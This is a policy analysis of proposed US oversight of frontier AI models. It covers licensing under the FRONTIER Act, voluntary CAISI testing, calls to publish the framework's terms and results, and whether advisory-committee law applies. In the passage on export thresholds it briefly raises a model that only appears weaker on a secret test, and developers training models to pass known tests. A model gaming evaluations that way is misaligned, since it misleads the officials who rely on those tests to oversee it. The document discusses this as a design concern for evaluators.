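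Critics of regulation worry most about delay. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said frontier developers "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and feared losing America's edge to China. Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't impose, but the bill's verification requirement would take effect slowly. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. Even if the Under Secretary licensed the first verification organisation that day, the largest developers would have until 28 August 2028 to hire one. By comparison, Google released two frontier models within two weeks this autumn. Mark and Scher regard slow administrative procedure as the largest obstacle to an approval system. The emergency power, however, would be available as soon as the bill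 became law.

Fixed thresholds can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Officials running a voluntary programme could ask those developers for access.

Expertise is scarce under either system, because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the developers or for a few small evaluators. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether enough independent organisations exist and how independent they are. A developer would choose its own assessor and presumably pay it. Before 2008, sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid credit rating agencies in a similar way, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that failed.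 The bill requires assessors to be independent of the industry, but it also makes licensed organisations almost immune from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. Those objections are mild evidence that developers didn't write the rules for themselves. The voluntary system isn't free of capture either, since three leading developers commented on the framework before anyone else outside government saw it.

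The case for a statute is strongest for the power to stop a release. The events of June 2026 showed that officials will use whatever power is available, and a law written for this purpose would at least make them give reasons and subject their decisions to judicial review. The case is weaker for testing, because CAISI and the British institute have usually obtained access by asking, and testing methods change every few months.

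Congress could therefore keep CAISI's testing voluntary and legislate only for emergencies, roughly by combining parts of the two House bills. The bills would need changes to fit together, because the CAISI bill bars any government body from regulating an activity using information about it that a developer gave CAISI. If CAISI learned from Alder's files that a model was about to cause a disaster, the Commerce Secretary might be barred from using those files to justify an emergency order. CAISI's own test results may fall outside the ban, but the bill doesn't make that clear.

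## What should be published about terms, participants and results

Congress could take years to pass a testing law, but the administration could publish the terms of its existing programme at any time. Senators, advocacy groups and smaller developers have all asked for more openness since August 2026.

### Who has asked, and for what

On 3 August, the day before the White House briefed companies on the framework, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials. The senators asked nine questions, including which laws the administration relies on to restrict models, whether independent experts can take part in the testing, and how a developer can contest a decision (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

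The senators argued mainly that customers may build their products on a Chinese model if they can't predict when the government might cut off an American one. They also asked how officials record their informal requests to change a model. A FOIA request can't uncover a change that an official asked for by phone and nobody wrote down.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but claimed that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They cited no law that creates this duty, so the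 claim is best read as a political argument. They also noted that Congress is trying to write its own rules and could learn from the administration's.

Smaller developers complain that they can't join a scheme whose terms they haven't seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so publishing it might not help many of these developers take part. But without the text, they can't confirm that they are exempt or show a worried customer that they haven't failed a review.

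In October, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked how much the large companies had influenced the rules. 李 describes their letter, which relied on press reports, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*. The senators said that an early ONCD draft from May would have required a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let the government block a model. They said the plan became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The senators asked for the drafts, meeting records and a 31-item questionnaire that ONCD had reportedly sent to industry.

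### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposed judging any review process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. The public record gives only partial answers:

1. **What makes a model covered?** The order's answer is cyber capability above a classified threshold. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict coverage before it finishes training.
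2. **How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?** The order allows up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model, but has no rule for what follows. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
3. **Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria?** The government and the developer choose partners together, and no criteria are public.
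4. **What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?** The order provides no appeal. De Mooy wants a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority.
5. **What will the public be told, and when?** The order promises the public nothing.

The fourth question matters a great deal if officials may impose export controls. In a purely voluntary programme it would hardly matter, because a developer that disagreed could release its model anyway.

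### The case for and against each item

*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the administration's defenders have given two reasons for keeping the framework private, which are national security and that the document is still evolving. The second reason is as weak here as it is in the FOIA lawsuit. National security is a much better reason, but it applies to some kinds of information far more than others.

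| Item | Strongest reason to publish | Strongest reason to withhold | Middle course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Outsiders can check whether officials have the powers they use | Officials need candid legal advice | List the statute behind each step, without the lawyers' memos |
| Framework's text | Developers can judge what they are agreeing to | It may hint at what the tests miss | Remove only the passages about tests |
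| Threshold for coverage | Developers can plan a launch | Developers could aim just below it | Publish a rough screen and keep the exact test secret |
| Participating developers | Outsiders can see whether refusing has consequences | It may reveal launch plans | Name each developer once its model is out |
| Trusted partners | Officials could use early access to reward friends | Spies would know whom to attack | Publish the criteria now and the names later |
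| Result for each model | Buyers learn what the testers concluded | Attackers learn about unfixed weaknesses | Publish the outcome first and the details after a fix |
| The tests | Outside experts can judge whether they are any good | Developers could train models to pass them | Let cleared independent experts inspect them |

The legal authority is the easiest item to publish, because naming a statute would not help a foreign spy. Biden's 2023 order named the main statute it relied on. Even if the lawyers' discussion of the June order stays private, officials could publish the conclusion in a page.

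The case for publishing the framework's text is almost as clear. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Britain's memoranda with developers give little detail, but they are public. American officials also seem to have wanted publicity for their framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials told companies at the August briefing they would hold a public event to promote it.

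### Naming developers and trusted partners

Some developers willingly announce that they took part. Besides OpenAI's statement about Astra, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026). A promise of confidentiality therefore mainly helps a company that hasn't announced its plans yet, or one that declined to take part.

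For the first of these companies, delaying publication is enough. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, hands over its model on 16 January 2027. If the government announced this the same day, Alder's rivals would know to expect a launch within weeks. By the public release on 1 March, that information would be of no use to them.

Whether to name developers that decline a review is a harder question. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wanted the government to name developers that refused access. Naming them would put pressure on companies that are supposed to be free to refuse, but if the names are kept secret, outsiders can't check whether developers can safely refuse. The government could instead publish the number of covered models released without a review, although there are so few frontier developers that people would probably guess the names.

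De Mooy describes the government's list of roughly 100 organisations approved as trusted partners as an industrial policy without accountability. The government could immediately publish its criteria for choosing them, which might include running critical infrastructure or having enough engineers to fix the flaws a model finds. Allies would also like to know whether they can qualify. When Axios asked about foreign governments in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't reply.

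The partners' names are more sensitive because of the risk of theft. Most of that risk disappears once everyone can use the model, so the government could publish the names at that point, if the developer agrees to reveal its customers. This wouldn't work for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic doesn't plan to offer to everyone. Officials could instead publish the number of partners in each sector, such as banking or water.

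### Results and tests

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, called the June order "a step in the right direction" in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. By August he was much more critical, arguing in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the purpose of an evaluation is to let a second party tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are sound, which a secret evaluation can't do.

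The order's stated purpose is to strengthen defenders, and a secret test can do that. But companies will probably want to mention the review to customers, and if they do, the public has a claim to know what the reviewers found.

De Mooy suggests that every review should end in one of five outcomes:

- The developer may proceed.
- It may proceed with conditions.
- It may release the model to a limited group.
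- It must wait for a fixed period while the government gathers more evidence.
- The government restricts the model under a named legal power.

The June order doesn't give anyone enough authority for the last two, so at present they would have to be requests or be based on another law.

Publishing the outcome with a brief reason would also make a review harder to misuse. In Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that an opaque procedure would let an administration block a model for political reasons and claim it was for security. A published reason could still be false, but outsiders could compare it with how officials treated similar models.

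If the government publishes outcomes, buyers may read "may proceed" as "safe". Londoño asked whether a developer that makes a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage if the government let it proceed. It probably could. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a drug's warning label didn't stop an injured patient from suing the manufacturer, and the framework doesn't even give formal approval. Still, the government should say which risks it tested for.

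A programme should publish detailed findings only after the developer has had time to fix the problem, as CISA does with software flaws. The delay can be short, since the British institute published its Mythos results within days. Senator Budd also allowed for such a delay in his letter about the halt to CAISI's reports.

De Mooy's minimum is a yearly report of how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 is a precedent from a far more secretive field. It requires an annual count of applications for surveillance orders, even though the orders themselves stay secret. If officials failed to report, De Mooy would have them notify an inspector general or Congress. If the failures continued, De Mooy would end the programme or require Congress to renew it.

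The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. If developers saw the questions, they could train a model on the answers, and the government would then learn very little from its score. But secret tests can also be bad. The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, which would let someone outside the government check its quality without publishing it. Officials could also release questions once they stop using them.

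### Thresholds in export rules

The government has long published thresholds for other technologies with military uses. De Mooy points out that export rules list key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware, while the government's methods for assessing them stay classified.

For ordinary symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks a message, the main threshold is a key length of 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 57-bit key takes about twice as long to guess. A company knows the length of its keys, so it can work out whether the rules apply before it builds the product. Another provision might exempt the product, but that provision is also public.

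The encryption rules include a 30-day review for some products. The maker sends a technical description to the export-control bureau, BIS, and a copy to a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. If BIS hasn't objected after 30 days, the maker can start exporting to many customers without a licence. BIS can pause the 30-day period if the application is incomplete. De Mooy wants a very similar system for AI models, with published rules, a secret technical assessment and a default outcome if the deadline passes.

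Companies design products around published thresholds. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly based on how fast the chips exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection that put it below the limit. BIS changed the rule a year later.

A developer could respond to a published cyber threshold in a similar way. If it made its model worse at hacking to avoid a review, the government should mostly welcome that. The danger is a model that only appears worse on the test. This is a good reason to keep the test secret, but a weaker reason to hide the general level of ability that triggers a review.

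A more basic weakness of the precedent is that nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its design. The usual substitute is a threshold for training computation, as in the EU's AI Act and Biden's order. De Mooy regards this as a useful screen but a poor definition of risk. Such a threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, and developers can stay just under it. Cheap additional training can also change what a finished model can do.

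Under a workable rule, the government could publish a computing figure or a plain description, such as the ability to take over a defended company network without human help. A model that might meet the description would then go to the classified test for a final answer.

Officials' public descriptions so far aren't precise enough for developers to tell which models the order covers. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the order should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to "incremental version numbers". Less than a month later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which sounds like an incremental version but reportedly had "Mythos-like" abilities. A developer relying on Sacks's description could easily have guessed wrong about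 whether such a model was covered.

### Whether the companies were an advisory committee

Section 3 of the June order told officials to design the framework with AI developers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 opens some outside advice of this kind to the public. *Federal Advisory Committees* (U.S. Code, 2023) defines an advisory committee as a committee, panel, task force "or other similar group" that the President or an agency establishes or utilises to obtain advice or recommendations. The definition excludes groups made up entirely of federal employees.

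An agency with an advisory committee must announce the committee's existence, balance the viewpoints of its members and normally hold its meetings in public. The agency must also let people inspect the committee's records, subject to FOIA, including drafts that officials gave the members. If the Act applied here, the agency could therefore have to let people inspect the draft framework that the companies commented on.

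A recent case shows how the Act can be useful. Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five scientists who disputed mainstream climate research and had them write a report. The Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) sued, complaining that the government had hidden the group for months and chosen only people with one point of view. The government replied that the group merely exchanged facts or information, which the Act permits in private. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported that Judge William Young rejected that argument.

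In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the court declared in January 2026 that the group was subject to the Act. It had earlier ordered the government to release some records withheld as privileged internal deliberation, according to the Climate Litigation Database. ONCD claims the same privilege for the AI framework.

The Act's security exemptions are fairly narrow. It exempts the CIA, and also the Director of National Intelligence's office if the director decides that national security prevents compliance. Neither ONCD nor the NSA is exempt, though they could close meetings that would reveal classified information. The companies' edits would also count as advice, since suggesting different rules is more than exchanging facts.

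But the three companies probably weren't a "group". In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act covers people who advise the government together, as opposed to a collection of individuals. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each sent back their own marked-up copy, they weren't a committee. Data Privacy and Security Insider wrote that they "jointly submitted edits". The word "jointly" would help a plaintiff, but it comes from a short summary of press reports. ONCD's questionnaire suggests that the companies acted separately, because each presumably answered for itself.

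Courts also read "established" and "utilized" narrowly. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a chapter in a legal sourcebook, describes a case in which a contractor assembled an expert panel for the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had required the panel and could approve its members, yet the court held that it had neither "established" nor "utilized" the panel. Listening to existing companies seems even further outside the Act.

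A plaintiff could argue instead that the companies became members of the officials' own working group. Environmental and transparency groups made this argument about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, alleging that industry lobbyists had taken part in its work. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. Nobody has reported that an AI company had either.

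The Act therefore probably doesn't apply to the companies on the known facts. The climate group was a much easier case because Wright chose its members, gave them a task and received a single report. Evidence that the companies met jointly on a regular basis, or agreed on one set of edits, would strengthen a claim under the Act about the AI framework. Some of that evidence might be in the records that Warren and Blumenthal requested.

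The President's newer AI task force raises the same issue. Interfax-Ukraine's *Білий дім створив робочу групу для вивчення ризиків та можливостей ШІ* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and that Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice are outside advisers. The government could say that neither adviser has a vote, and Clayton might be able to use his office's exemption.

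### What the letters have produced

By early December there was no known public reply to any of the letters. The senators' August deadline passed at the beginning of September, and the White House didn't respond to repeated questions from CBS News that month. Warren and Blumenthal had asked for answers by 19 October. On 30 October, ONCD refused to release any pages to Protect Democracy, the closest thing to an official answer so far.

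Democrats will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so the senators will be harder to ignore. A committee could then demand the framework and the companies' comments. The administration could still claim executive privilege, and lawsuits over such claims can last for years.

Officials might offer Congress a private briefing to avoid a fight. That would suit the classified threshold and the tests, which Congress needs to understand but shouldn't publish. It would be a poor substitute for releasing the rules. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes nine private forums on AI that the Senate held in 2023, where technology executives had extraordinary access to senators. The Senate never released a full public record.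 A private briefing on the framework could still leave smaller developers without a copy of the terms, even if more people in Washington had read them.
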